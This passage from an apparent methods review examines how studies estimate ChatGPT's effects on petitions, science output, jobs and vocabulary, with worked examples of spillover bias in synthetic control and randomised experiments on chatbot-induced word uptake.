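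Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, compared the eleven weeks in between with the 65 weeks before the trial, using Australia as the control. They left out the trial itself because they did not know who had access then. People in all four countries could already use ChatGPT, and signs of its use were similar before the launch. Subtracting Australia's change should therefore remove the effect of chatbots in general and leave the effect of having a writing tool built into the site. Workarounds were a smaller problem than in Italy, since Australians who wanted AI help could open ChatGPT.

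The texts changed considerably:

| Feature of petitions | Before the tool | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (49%) |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades (19%) |
| Variety of vocabulary (distinct words as a share of each 50) | 0.80 | +0.05 (6%) |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.06 (23%) |

The most common verbs in petition titles had been plain ones such as *stop* and *let*, but verbs such as *implement* and *establish* became much more frequent. To measure similarity, Corpus and colleagues used a language model to turn each petition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared every pair from the same country and week. Results from a classifier trained to recognise the tool's output suggest that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions where people had access to it.

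Petitions did not become more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. A large benefit is therefore unlikely. If half of the petitions came from the tool, a rise of 1.3 points across all petitions would mean a rise of 2.6 points among the AI-written ones, which is small compared with the roughly 35 per cent of all petitions that ever received a comment. The interval also includes zero, so the result does not establish harm.

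This is surprising, because independent raters thought that petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. Longer and more varied petitions had also done better before the tool existed. But length may have been a sign of a committed author, who would also have shared the petition with friends, and authors don't become more committed because a tool adds 50 words to their petition. Corpus and colleagues offer this as one of three possible explanations. The others are that the extra text had little substance and that readers suspected AI.

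The comparison still has only four countries. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends did not match, so the researchers used only Australia as the control in the main analysis. A synthetic control that included all three gave consistent results. The launch also coincided with the start of the war in Gaza on 7 October and, a week later, Australia's referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, both of which could have changed what people petitioned about. Petitions on the same subject would naturally resemble each other, so these events could more easily explain the rise in similarity than the rise in length. Corpus and colleagues report that the countries' trends became parallel again once Australians had the tool, but this does not show whether the gaps between the countries closed.

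The researchers also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. A writer's second petition was 39 per cent longer than the first when the tool arrived between the two, and 6 per cent longer when it arrived after both. Dividing 1.39 by 1.06 gives a 31 per cent increase that cannot come from a change in who was writing.

The same calculation for success does not support their conclusion that access was associated with worse results. The odds of a comment fell by 25 per cent from the first petition to the second among people who gained the tool in between, and by 18 per cent among people who had it for neither petition. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The odds fell most, by 34 per cent, among people who had the tool for both petitions, and their access had not changed.

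### People who chose to use AI

When there is no ban or staged release to study, researchers often compare people who took up AI with people who did not. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) dated each scientist's adoption of AI to their first preprint with detectable signs of AI writing. After adoption, these scientists posted about a third more papers than non-adopters on arXiv, and over 50% more on preprint sites for biology and the social sciences.

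Dating adoption by a scientist's first AI-assisted paper creates its own problem, because a scientist can only "adopt" AI by posting a paper. Suppose a scientist posts one paper every ten months on average, at random times, and AI changes nothing. In the twelve months before adoption, they would post 1.2 papers on average. The twelve months starting with the AI-assisted paper would contain that paper plus an average of 1.2 others, or 2.2 in all, an apparent rise of 83 per cent.

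Leaving out the month of adoption removes this artefact but not genuine selection, since a scientist about to finish several projects has more reason than usual to look for help with writing. Detection errors add to the problem, because some "non-adopters" are users whom the detector missed.

Bao and colleagues faced the same problem when they studied readership. They compared preprints by the same senior author and found that those with signs of ChatGPT use ranked about two percentiles higher in views and downloads, but not significantly higher in citations. Comparing within authors removes differences in reputation, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT attracted the readers or authors used it on the papers they thought most likely to attract them.

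Sudden losses of access can help because nobody chooses the date of an outage. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) reports that hedge funds which adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 per cent more a year, after adjustment for risk, than funds which did not. (Another version gives 2 to 4 per cent.) Well-run funds may have adopted it sooner, which could explain the difference. The study therefore also uses ChatGPT outages, which remove access without changing how well a fund is run. Bonabi and colleagues make a similar argument for studying the Italian ban instead of gradual adoption. However, studying the ban shows the effect only on people who had already chosen to use ChatGPT, and they may benefit from it more than others would.

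### Occupations ranked by exposure

Researchers can also avoid self-selection by ranking occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do, regardless of who used it, because nobody chooses an occupation's exposure. But no occupation has exactly zero exposure, so researchers have to compare occupations with high exposure to those with low exposure.

Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, showed that this needs a stronger assumption than ordinary parallel trends. Write $ATT(a \mid b)$ for the effect that exposure $a$ would have on occupations whose actual exposure is $b$. Even if all occupations would have moved in parallel without AI, comparing high exposure $h$ with low exposure $l$ gives

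$$ATT(h \mid h) - ATT(l \mid l) = \underbrace{ATT(h \mid h) - ATT(l \mid h)}_{\text{effect of more exposure}} + \underbrace{ATT(l \mid h) - ATT(l \mid l)}_{\text{difference between occupations}}$$

Suppose AI raises pay by 5 per cent in highly exposed occupations and by 3 per cent in the others. If the highly exposed occupations would also have gained 5 per cent from low exposure, their extra exposure had no effect on pay. Comparing the two groups would still give an estimated effect of 2 percentage points.

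The stronger assumption, called strong parallel trends, is that different occupations would respond alike to the same exposure, which removes the last term. Researchers cannot test this with data from before the release, because no occupation had yet been exposed to ChatGPT.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known use of this design, analysed records from the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected each employer as a whole.

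Interest rates are a serious rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap. If $\tau$ is the effect of exposure, $\rho$ is the effect of sensitivity to interest rates, and each unit of exposure comes with $\delta$ more of that sensitivity, the estimated effect of exposure is

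$$\tau + \rho\,\delta$$

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations within the same company, which controls for job cuts that affect all staff equally but not for cuts that fall mainly on junior programmers. Companies that need to save money often stop hiring beginners first. An earlier rise in interest rates, before chatbots existed, would be a useful placebo test. If employment also fell then for young people in the same occupations, relative to other workers, part of the 13 per cent decline probably has nothing to do with AI.

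Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no effect on either, and their confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1 per cent. Interest rates rose in Denmark as well, but users and non-users in the same occupation should be about equally sensitive to them. However, workers or their employers decided who would use a chatbot, so self-selection is again a problem.

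Both results can be right. A company could keep its current staff on the same pay and hours while hiring fewer beginners, and a comparison of workers who already have jobs would largely miss the drop in hiring.

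## Whether the no-spillover assumption holds

ChatGPT's release can change a control unit even if nobody in it uses the product. For example, people who leave a forum that a chatbot can replace may join a control forum that it cannot replace. Such spillovers make the estimated effect too small if they move the controls in the same direction as the treated units, and too large if they move them in the opposite direction.

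### How the release reaches control units

Non-users encounter words typical of ChatGPT in other people's writing and speech, and may start to use them. Yakura and colleagues simulated such copying among 2,000 speakers, each with about six neighbours. At the start, a tenth of the speakers preferred a particular word. At each step, one speaker adopted the preference of a random neighbour or, once in 200 times, picked a new preference at random. The researchers then added a hub that always preferred the word and connected it to between 0.5 and 10 per cent of the speakers. The word spread much further than it did from a single speaker who also always preferred it but had ordinary connections. The researchers programmed the speakers to copy each other, so the simulation is not evidence of how much real people do so.

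If non-users copy the language of users, a study that compares the two groups will underestimate the effect. Suppose ChatGPT makes users say *delve* 20 per cent more often, and non-users say it 12 per cent more often because they hear it from users. The comparison gives an effect of only 7 per cent (1.20 / 1.12 = 1.07).

When the units are words, copying between speakers does not violate the no-spillover assumption. A non-user who picks up *delve* from another speaker adds to the count for *delve*, so the podcast estimate includes second-hand adoption. The controls in that study are other words, and the release contaminates them only if it changes how often people say them.

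The release could change how often people use the control words because some words can replace others, as *delve* can replace *explore*. The release can also change what people talk about. A podcast that spends an hour on chatbots has less time for space missions, so the word *Mars* becomes rarer.

Users can also move between platforms. If someone leaves Stack Overflow for one of the control forums, the move enters the comparison twice, as a loss on one side and a gain on the other. Even a few such moves can bias the estimate if the control forum is small. Stack Overflow had about 60,000 posts a week before the release, so a fall of 15 per cent is 9,000 posts. If 1 per cent of those went to a control forum with 900 posts a week (an invented figure), that forum would grow by 10 per cent. With four equally weighted controls, that growth would add about 2.4 log points to the estimated fall.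 Few programmers would take their questions to a mathematics forum, but on Reddit a person who no longer needs the advice communities might well spend the time in a hobby community.

| What the release does | How the control changes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users copy the words of users (people as units) | Same direction as the treated group | Too small |
| A favoured word replaces a control word | Opposite direction | Too large |
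| Users move from the treated platform to a control platform | Opposite direction | Too large |
| People talk more about AI and less about other things | Either direction | Too small or too large |

### How large the bias is

Suppose that a synthetic control would have matched the treated unit exactly if there had been no release. Let $\tau$ be the effect of the release on the treated unit, $s_j$ its effect on donor $j$, and $w_j$ the donor's weight. The measured gap is then

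$$\text{gap}_t = \big[Y_{1t}(0) + \tau\big] - \sum_j w_j\big[Y_{jt}(0) + s_j\big] = \tau - \sum_j w_j s_j$$

The gap equals the effect on the treated unit minus the weighted average effect on its donors, so the estimate is biased unless that average is zero. Sakaguchi and Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, derive the same bias for the standard method. Difference-in-differences also has this bias, with equal weights on the controls.

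In science and technology podcasts, *delve* was 44 per cent above its synthetic control. Because the analysis uses logarithms, correcting for spillover means multiplying that ratio by the change the release caused in the donors. If the release made the donors 5 per cent more common, the full rise in *delve* is 51 per cent (1.44 × 1.05 = 1.51). If *delve* displaced the donors and made them 5 per cent rarer, the full rise is 37 per cent (1.44 × 0.95 = 1.37).

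Spillover could explain the whole gap only if the release had made the donor words 31 per cent rarer, which is hard to believe. But the 36 words ChatGPT favours most rose by only 11 per cent on average, and a 10 per cent fall in their donor words would explain all of that rise.

Displacement by *delve* alone is unlikely to lower the synthetic control by even 5 per cent. The researchers matched donor words to *delve* on frequency, so the donors must be about as common. Suppose *delve* and *convey* each appeared in 200 of every 10,000 episodes at first, and *delve* then rose by 88. If a quarter of the new uses replaced *convey*, that word would become 11 per cent rarer. *Convey* has 16 per cent of the weight in the synthetic control, so the control would fall by less than 2 per cent.

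A change of topic could bias the synthetic control more. *Dose*, *trauma*, *Mars* and *Marine* together have nearly half of the weight. If podcasters talked about AI instead and each of these words became 10 per cent rarer, the synthetic control would fall by almost 5 per cent. There could also be a smaller bias in the other direction, because *cloning*, *representation* and *grid* may have become more common as people discussed cloned voices, machine learning and the electricity that data centres use. These three words together have 4.5 per cent of the weight, so even if they all doubled in frequency, the synthetic control would rise by only about 3 per cent.

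Synthetic control can be more vulnerable to spillovers than difference-in-differences because it puts most of the weight on a few donors. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, add that the method may favour donors that the treatment also affects. When two neighbouring states have close economic ties, their outcomes tend to move together, so the neighbour gets a large weight. The same ties then carry the effect of a new policy across the border.

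### Effects that all units share

Now suppose that the release changes every unit, treated or not, by the same amount $c$, and the treated unit by a further $\tau$. The weights sum to one, so

$$\text{gap}_t = (\tau + c) - \sum_j w_j\,c = \tau$$

Any part of the effect that a word shares with its donors disappears from the estimate, as in the example of *delve* and *borrow*. If ChatGPT had made every word in podcasts 10 per cent more common, the total rise in *delve* would be 58 per cent (1.44 × 1.10), but the study's estimate would still be 44 per cent. Adding more donors would not help, because they would all have risen by the same 10 per cent.

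These designs therefore estimate a relative effect, which is how much more the release changed the treated unit than its controls. This can differ greatly from the total effect, which is the difference from a world without the release. An estimated fall of 15 per cent on Stack Overflow would result if ChatGPT had reduced posting by 15 per cent there and not at all on the control forums, or if it had reduced posting by 20 per cent on Stack Overflow and by 6 per cent on the others (0.80 / 0.94 = 0.85). Measuring how much public knowledge-sharing the world has lost requires the total effect on all the forums, which cannot be estimated from this comparison.

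Placebo tests don't reveal a shared effect either, because a placebo word's gap is also the difference between that word and a weighted average of others, so $c$ cancels. Yakura and colleagues report that the average change in slope at the release, over all 3,535 words, was close to zero (0.004). An equal rise in every word would also have given an average near zero, so this result isn't evidence that ChatGPT had no effect on most of the vocabulary.

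### The defence in the podcast study

Yakura and colleagues call the no-spillover assumption the binding one in their study and say they cannot guarantee it. They rely on two donor filters. One keeps only words with GPT scores near zero, and the other removes the 20 words closest in meaning to the treated word.

The first filter can catch words that ChatGPT tends to replace with any of the words it uses often in its edits, not just *delve*, because the replaced words have negative scores. But the score measures only how the models edit scientific abstracts, so it contains no information about topics. *Gpu* and *python*, whose rise ChatGPT probably contributed to, have scores near the middle of the range, as do *vector*, *queries* and *transcript*, which also rose. Words like these can pass both filters.

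*Delve* also rose in the variant without these filters, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on excluding near-synonyms. But this check can't detect contamination that affects both the words the filters exclude and the words they keep.

Their fallback argument is that even if the release did affect the donors, the differential effect between favoured and neutral words still reflects ChatGPT's preferences. To see when this is right, split the effect on word $j$ into three parts:

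$$s_j = c + g_j + h_j$$

Here $c$ is the same for all words, $g_j$ comes from ChatGPT's preference for or against the word, and $h_j$ comes from changes in what people talk about. For *delve*, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \Big(g_{\text{delve}} - \sum_j w_j g_j\Big) + \Big(h_{\text{delve}} - \sum_j w_j h_j\Big)$$

If topics did not matter, the second bracket would be zero and the argument would hold. For any value of $c$, a positive gap would mean that people took up *delve* more than the donor words because ChatGPT prefers it. Displacement would exaggerate the effect, since each swap adds a use of *delve* and removes a use of a donor word, but the sign would still be correct.

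The argument fails if the second bracket is large. *Delve*, unlike *Mars* and *dose*, fits almost any subject. If the release shifted conversations from space and medicine to AI, *delve* would rise above its synthetic control even if no speaker had picked up any words from ChatGPT. The gap would be an effect of the release, but not of ChatGPT's word preferences. The study's comparison across the whole vocabulary only partly addresses this problem, because many of the highest-scoring words, such as *meticulous* and *intricate*, also fit any subject. Donor words that fit as many subjects as *delve*, such as *convey*, would be safer.

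### Dropping suspect donors

The simplest fix for spillover is to leave out every control that the release may have affected. Researchers have to know which ones those are, and the remaining controls, known as pure donors, must still be able to match the treated unit.

Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, show that excluding a control that the event may have affected can worsen the fit. They revisit a well-known estimate of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's GDP per person. Austria makes up 42 per cent of the synthetic West Germany, but reunification may have hurt Austria too, by diverting West German demand and investment to the East. Without Austria, the typical error before reunification more than doubles, from 119 to 261 dollars. The estimated average loss grows from 1,570 to 2,387 dollars a year, and Di Stefano and Mellace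 attribute most of that increase to the worse fit.

Dropping donors loses much less information when the donors are words, because there are thousands of candidates. The two filters in the podcast study are a version of this repair. It is hard, though, to find words that the release certainly did not affect. Platform comparisons have far fewer controls to spare. Removing the Russian and Chinese forums from the Stack Overflow comparison leaves two mathematics forums.

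### Estimating the spillover together with the effect

Di Stefano and Mellace's inclusive synthetic control keeps Austria in the donor pool and corrects for the spillover afterwards. They build a synthetic West Germany that includes Austria and a synthetic Austria that includes West Germany. Let $\tau$ be the effect on West Germany and $s$ the effect on Austria. By the bias formula, the two measured gaps are

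$$\text{gap}_{WG} = \tau - 0.42\,s \qquad\qquad \text{gap}_{A} = s - 0.33\,\tau$$

because West Germany has a weight of 0.33 in the synthetic Austria. These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$\tau = \frac{\text{gap}_{WG} + 0.42\,\text{gap}_A}{1 - 0.42 \times 0.33}$$

The average gaps were −1,570 dollars for West Germany and +304 dollars for Austria. Substituting these values gives an effect on West Germany of about −1,675 dollars, or −1,677 with unrounded weights.

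| Average effect on GDP per person, 1990–2003 (dollars a year) | West Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, each country in the other's donor pool | −1,570 | +304 |
| Each country dropped from the other's donor pool | −2,387 | +418 |
| Inclusive method | −1,677 | −254 |
| Simplified version, with West Germany dropped from the synthetic Austria only | −1,394 | +418 |

The correction changes the result for West Germany by only 7 per cent, much less than the choice between the repairs does. Di Stefano and Mellace regard the positive figures for Austria as implausible and treat the negative one as evidence for their method. This evidence is weak because Austria's estimate is well within the range of the placebo countries (p = 15/16).

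The inclusive method allows spillovers of any size or direction, but researchers must list the affected units in advance and have at least one pure donor. It also magnifies any mismatch in the two synthetic controls. Here the two countries' weights in each other's synthetic controls are 0.42 and 0.33, so the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.42 × 0.33), or 1.16. If both weights were 0.9, it would be 5.3.

Cao and Dowd's estimator is more general. They build a synthetic control for every unit, including those they think are unaffected, and specify in advance what form spillovers can take, for example that only neighbouring states are affected, or that all neighbours are affected equally. They then find the effects that, when subtracted from the later data, bring all the units as close as possible to their synthetic controls again.

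To compare the repairs, they simulated 51 units with a true effect of 5 on the treated unit and a spillover of 3 on each of 13 others. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of each method, including their adapted version of the inclusive one:

| | Pure donors closely resemble the treated unit | Moderately different | Very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the affected donors | 1.10 | 1.92 | 3.81 |
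| Inclusive method | 1.09 | 2.11 | 4.64 |
| Cao and Dowd's estimator | 1.18 | 1.46 | 1.48 |

When good pure donors are available, dropping the other donors works about as well as any other method. When they aren't, Cao and Dowd's estimator does better because it can extrapolate beyond the pure donors by giving them negative weights. The simulated units follow a linear model, which makes extrapolation safe, but it may be less safe with real data.

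None of this recovers an effect that all the controls share. Suppose that the release changes the treated unit by $\tau$ and every control by $s$, and let $b_i$ be the treated unit's weight in the synthetic version of control $i$. The gaps are

$$\text{gap}_1 = \tau - s \qquad\qquad \text{gap}_i = s - \big[b_i\tau + (1-b_i)s\big] = -b_i(\tau - s)$$

Every gap depends only on the difference $\tau - s$, so a rise of 51 per cent in *delve* and 5 per cent in all other words would leave the same gaps as a rise of 44 per cent in *delve* alone. Cao and Dowd show that their estimator fails when the spillover is the same on every control. It can often work when spillovers reach every unit if researchers assume more about their pattern, for example that they shrink with distance from the treated unit.

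### How much depends on the assumed structure

The estimated effect of California's tobacco programme depends on the assumed spillover structure. Cao and Dowd allowed for spillovers into the three states that border California and for other states' own tobacco policies. They estimate that cigarette sales in Nevada were 27 packs per person higher two years after the programme began, perhaps because Californians shopped across the border. Nevada has a large weight in the standard synthetic California, so the rise in its sales makes California's fall look bigger. After the correction, the estimated effect on California in the first two years is no longer significant.

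Sakaguchi and Tagawa studied the same programme and found that it reduced smoking in other states. Their model does not require control states that the programme left unaffected. Instead, each state's cigarette sales depend on sales in the states linked to it. The researchers choose the links beforehand, and a single number, $\rho$, sets the strength of all of them. If sales in linked states normally rise and fall together, $\rho$ is positive, and a fall in California's sales must then lower sales in the linked states, so the model cannot represent smokers buying fewer cigarettes in California and more in Nevada.

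The same restriction would be a serious problem for words. It is easy to map words by similarity of meaning, but one positive $\rho$ cannot describe both the words that a new word displaces and the words that spread with it. For example, *delve* may displace *explore*, while people who pick up *delve* also pick up *meticulous*.

The inclusive method looks more practical for podcasts, at least for checking a few suspects. Suppose that *convey* turned out to be 10 log points above its own synthetic control, in which *delve* had a weight of 0.1. The corrected rise in *delve* would be

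$$\frac{36.5 + 0.161 \times 10}{1 - 0.161 \times 0.1} = 38.7 \text{ log points}$$

or 47 per cent instead of 44. The calculation treats all the other donors as unaffected, which is the very thing in doubt. Cao and Dowd offer a test of such assumptions, based on how well the units match their synthetic controls after the correction. They stress that failing the test counts against the assumed structure but passing it does not confirm it, particularly with few periods after the event.

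### Screening donors for spillover

Researchers can also use the data to help identify which donors to drop. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee, 2024) forecasts each donor's value at the time of the event from all donors' values in the period before, and excludes the donor if its actual value falls outside the forecast range.

They tested this on 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 possible donors, of which 80 per cent had a spillover of −2. Using all donors gave a bias of 1.6, matching the formula (0.8 × 2). Screening removed nearly all of the avoidable bias when the donors were not very noisy. It was much less effective when the noise was about as large as the spillover, though averaging the data over five periods helped. They also added a fake donor, a noisy copy of the treated unit, to the German and Californian data,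 and screening detected it both times.

ChatGPT is a harder case because its effects on speech built up slowly. A one-month forecast would test the donors in December 2022, when hardly any spillover could have happened, so most contaminated words would pass. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee recommend averaging over longer periods when spillovers are delayed. But the main estimate for *delve* covers months 13 to 18, and six years of earlier data contain only four 18-month periods, far too few to fit a forecast based on a hundred donors.

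Screening also rejects good donors. An 80 per cent forecast range excludes about one unaffected donor in five by chance, and any other event at the same time can push a donor outside its range. Losing good donors does little harm if the rest can still match the treated unit, which is likely when the donors are thousands of words but unlikely when they are four forums.

O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee give an upper limit on the bias from any remaining spillovers, which is the number of donors times the largest weight times the largest spillover. For *delve*, with 11 donors, the limit is 2.6 times the largest spillover. This is looser than necessary for ordinary synthetic control, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one, so the bias cannot exceed the largest spillover.

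Unlike the other repairs, screening could in principle detect an effect that all the controls share. The forecasts use only data from before the event, so if the use of every word rose, most donors would be above their forecasts. But this compares each word with its own past, so longer episodes would again look like an effect of ChatGPT.

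## What randomised experiments add

Every design so far depends on an assumption about how words, forums or countries would have changed without ChatGPT. Randomised experiments depend on fewer such assumptions because researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. In April 2026, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment (they recorded their plan in advance) to test whether a short exchange with a chatbot changes the words a person says.

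### A picture game with a chatbot

The 496 participants each played 12 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, a participant saw six pictures and exchanged messages with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to work out which picture was the target. The participant then described the target aloud.

The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as *cup* and *mug*, *fix* and *repair*, or *cracked* and *fractured*. They randomly assigned each participant's chatbot one of two sets of words. A chatbot assigned *mug* used that word even if the participant had just typed *cup*. Each word came up in four of the 12 rounds.

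Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles. After that, they described three new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present, for an imagined future player. Finally, they chose which of the two synonyms they preferred for each of nine pictures.

| | Chatbot's word | Other word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% | 44 points |
| Descriptions of new pictures afterwards | 58% | 23% | 36 points |
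| Choice between the two words | 63% | 37% | 26 points |

(The first two rows don't add up to 100 per cent because a description can contain both words or neither. The 36 comes from unrounded figures and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 38.)

Most of the gap therefore remained after the puzzles, even for pictures that participants had never discussed with the chatbot. When the researchers asked the 496 participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 (3 per cent) mentioned the pattern, so deliberate imitation is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

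### What the game does and does not establish

When the chatbot's word is assigned at random, people's existing habits cannot produce a gap between how often they use that word and how often they use the alternative. Suppose that 80 per cent of people always say *cup*, 20 per cent always say *mug*, and the chatbot has no effect. Participants whose chatbot says *cup* then use its word 80 per cent of the time, and those whose chatbot says *mug* use its word 20 per cent of the time. If the groups are equal in size, participants use the chatbot's word 50 per cent of the time on average, so the gap is zero. Random assignment also rules out that the chatbot was only repeating words that were already becoming more common, which is hard to exclude in studies of podcasts.

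The experiment shows that reading a chatbot's words can change what people say aloud a few minutes later. It is less clear that their vocabulary changed, because participants described the new pictures for another player of the same game and so had reason to keep the game's names for things. The gap was smaller when they chose the word they preferred, which fits this explanation, although seeing both words may also have reminded them of their usual one. Recording the same people talking about something else a day later would be a stricter test.

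The 36-point difference also overstates the effect of encountering a word compared with encountering neither, because every participant encountered one word from each pair. Together, the two words appeared in 81 per cent of later descriptions (58 + 23). If that total would have been the same without the chatbot, each word would have averaged 40.5 per cent. In that case, encountering a word raised its use by 17.5 points and lowered the other word's use by the same amount.

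The experiment took place in one session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The researchers also chose familiar words with no strong difference in formality, whereas *delve* is rarer and more formal than *explore*. A rare word might be easier to pick up because it stands out, or harder because people have fewer occasions to say it.

Ordinary use also differs from the game because people ask for help with many subjects and no rule fixes the chatbot's synonyms. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found in transcripts of real ChatGPT conversations that people adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as they do to another person. This makes it more believable that the game's result holds outside the laboratory, but the transcripts show only what people type during a conversation, not what they say afterwards.

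### Other experiments on wording and views

A second experiment found an effect that faded quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and completed a questionnaire about their values. For the second dilemma only, the researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and 50 to read a fixed AI-written text about it. They had told the chatbots not to recommend anything.

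Their estimate is a difference-in-differences, the change among people who talked to a chatbot minus the change among those who read the text. Random assignment justifies the parallel-trends assumption here. Talking to the chatbot moved people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 and none was significant.

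Both groups encountered AI-written text, so this is the effect of adding a conversation to reading, not of AI compared with no AI. The conversations also took about four minutes longer, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from that of thinking about the dilemma for longer. The fading is not a general rule. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had an effect that lasted two weeks.

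Participants' wording changed as well, though the evidence for this is weaker. Their advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its vocabulary with their own chatbot's messages than with messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Some of that overlap may have started with the participants. For example, a person who keeps mentioning rent gets replies about rent and then writes advice about rent. This explanation is plausible because Blevins found that chatbots adapt to their users much more strongly than people adapt to each other. The picture game avoids the problem because its chatbot could not copy the participant's choice between synonyms.

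Randomisation removes selection bias only from comparisons between the randomly assigned groups. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Extensive users wrote nearly 70 per cent more essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and 28 of the 55 generated little or none of their text with it. Someone without a strong opinion may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would have been more likely to stay neutral anyway.

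In a separate test, Abdulhai and colleagues gave language models 86 essay drafts from 2021, along with the expert feedback the writers had received. The writers' own revisions serve as the counterfactual. The models changed the meaning more than the writers had, and in a common direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. This is good evidence of what AI editing does to a text, but it does not show that the writers' own wording or views would change.

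### Why 36 points cannot become 44 per cent

The picture game result is the difference, in percentage points, between how often speakers choose each of two words when they have to name something in a picture. The podcast result, in which *delve* rose 44 per cent above its synthetic control, is a proportional change in the share of episodes that contain one rare word. Because the measures differ, the picture game result does not explain the size of the podcast result.

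Suppose *delve* appears in 2 per cent of episodes, as in the invented table at the start. A rise of 44 per cent would take it to 2.88 per cent, an increase of 0.88 percentage points. A rise of 36 percentage points would take it to 38 per cent, or 19 times its original frequency.

To connect the two results, one would need to know how many speakers the chatbot reached and how much each of them changed. Suppose that each episode has one speaker and one occasion on which *delve* would fit. Let $p_0$ be the original probability of choosing it, $u$ the share of speakers whom ChatGPT influenced, and $d$ the increase in their probability of choosing it. The proportional rise is then

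$$\frac{u\,d}{p_0}$$

With $p_0$ at 2 per cent, any $u$ and $d$ whose product is 0.88 points would give a rise of 44 per cent:

| Assumed effect on an influenced speaker | Their probability of saying *delve* | Share of speakers influenced |
|---|---|---|
| 36 points more | 38% | 2.4% |
| 17.5 points more | 19.5% | 5% |
| Odds doubled | 3.9% | 46% |

The last two rows apply the same experimental result to *delve* in different ways. The rise from 40.5 to 58 per cent can be described as an increase of 17.5 percentage points or as a rough doubling of the odds. Both describe the same change for a common word, but they imply very different effects for a rare one. The experiment cannot show which applies to rare words, because it did not include any.

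Speakers also influence one another. They may copy *delve* from others, or avoid it once it is known as a sign of AI writing. An experiment on isolated individuals cannot measure either effect, however many people take part.

### Varying how many people have access

To measure those effects, researchers can randomise whole communities. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, describe a two-stage design that randomly assigns each community a share of members to treat, then randomly selects those members. Economists have used such designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers, loans and help with finding work, according to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026). In one cash transfer trial, which *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) revisits, a third of the units received the treatment in some groups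 of villages and two thirds in others.

Suppose a company released a chatbot this way in a set of towns that had never had one. The invented figures below show how many of every 10,000 recorded conversations contain *delve*.

| Share of town with access | People with access | People without access | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 200 | 200 |
| 25% | 260 | 210 | 222.5 |
| 75% | 290 | 240 | 277.5 |
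| 100% | 310 | | 310 |

The direct effect is the difference between people with and without access in the same town, which is 50 in both kinds of mixed town. The indirect effect is the difference between people without access in a mixed town and people in towns where nobody has it. The indirect effect is 10 when a quarter of the town has access and 40 when three quarters do, because people without access hear the word more often when more of the town has access.

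An ordinary experiment within one town would measure only the 50. The total effect of giving everyone access is 110, the difference between the last town average and the first, and it can be measured because some towns have no access. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control cannot recover this total effect when the controls share part of it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a two-stage randomised trial of a medical chatbot in a large Chinese hospital, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They first randomly divided the physicians into two groups. In one group, a random half of each physician's patients got access to the chatbot before their appointment, and in the other, no patients did. The chatbot usually warned against medicines and readily recommended tests. Access reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage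 points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent.

Only 17 per cent of patients with access used the chatbot. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives a fall of 27 points among those who did, provided that the offer had no effect on patients who did not use it. This solves the essay experiment's problem of self-selected users, because the calculation starts from randomly assigned groups.

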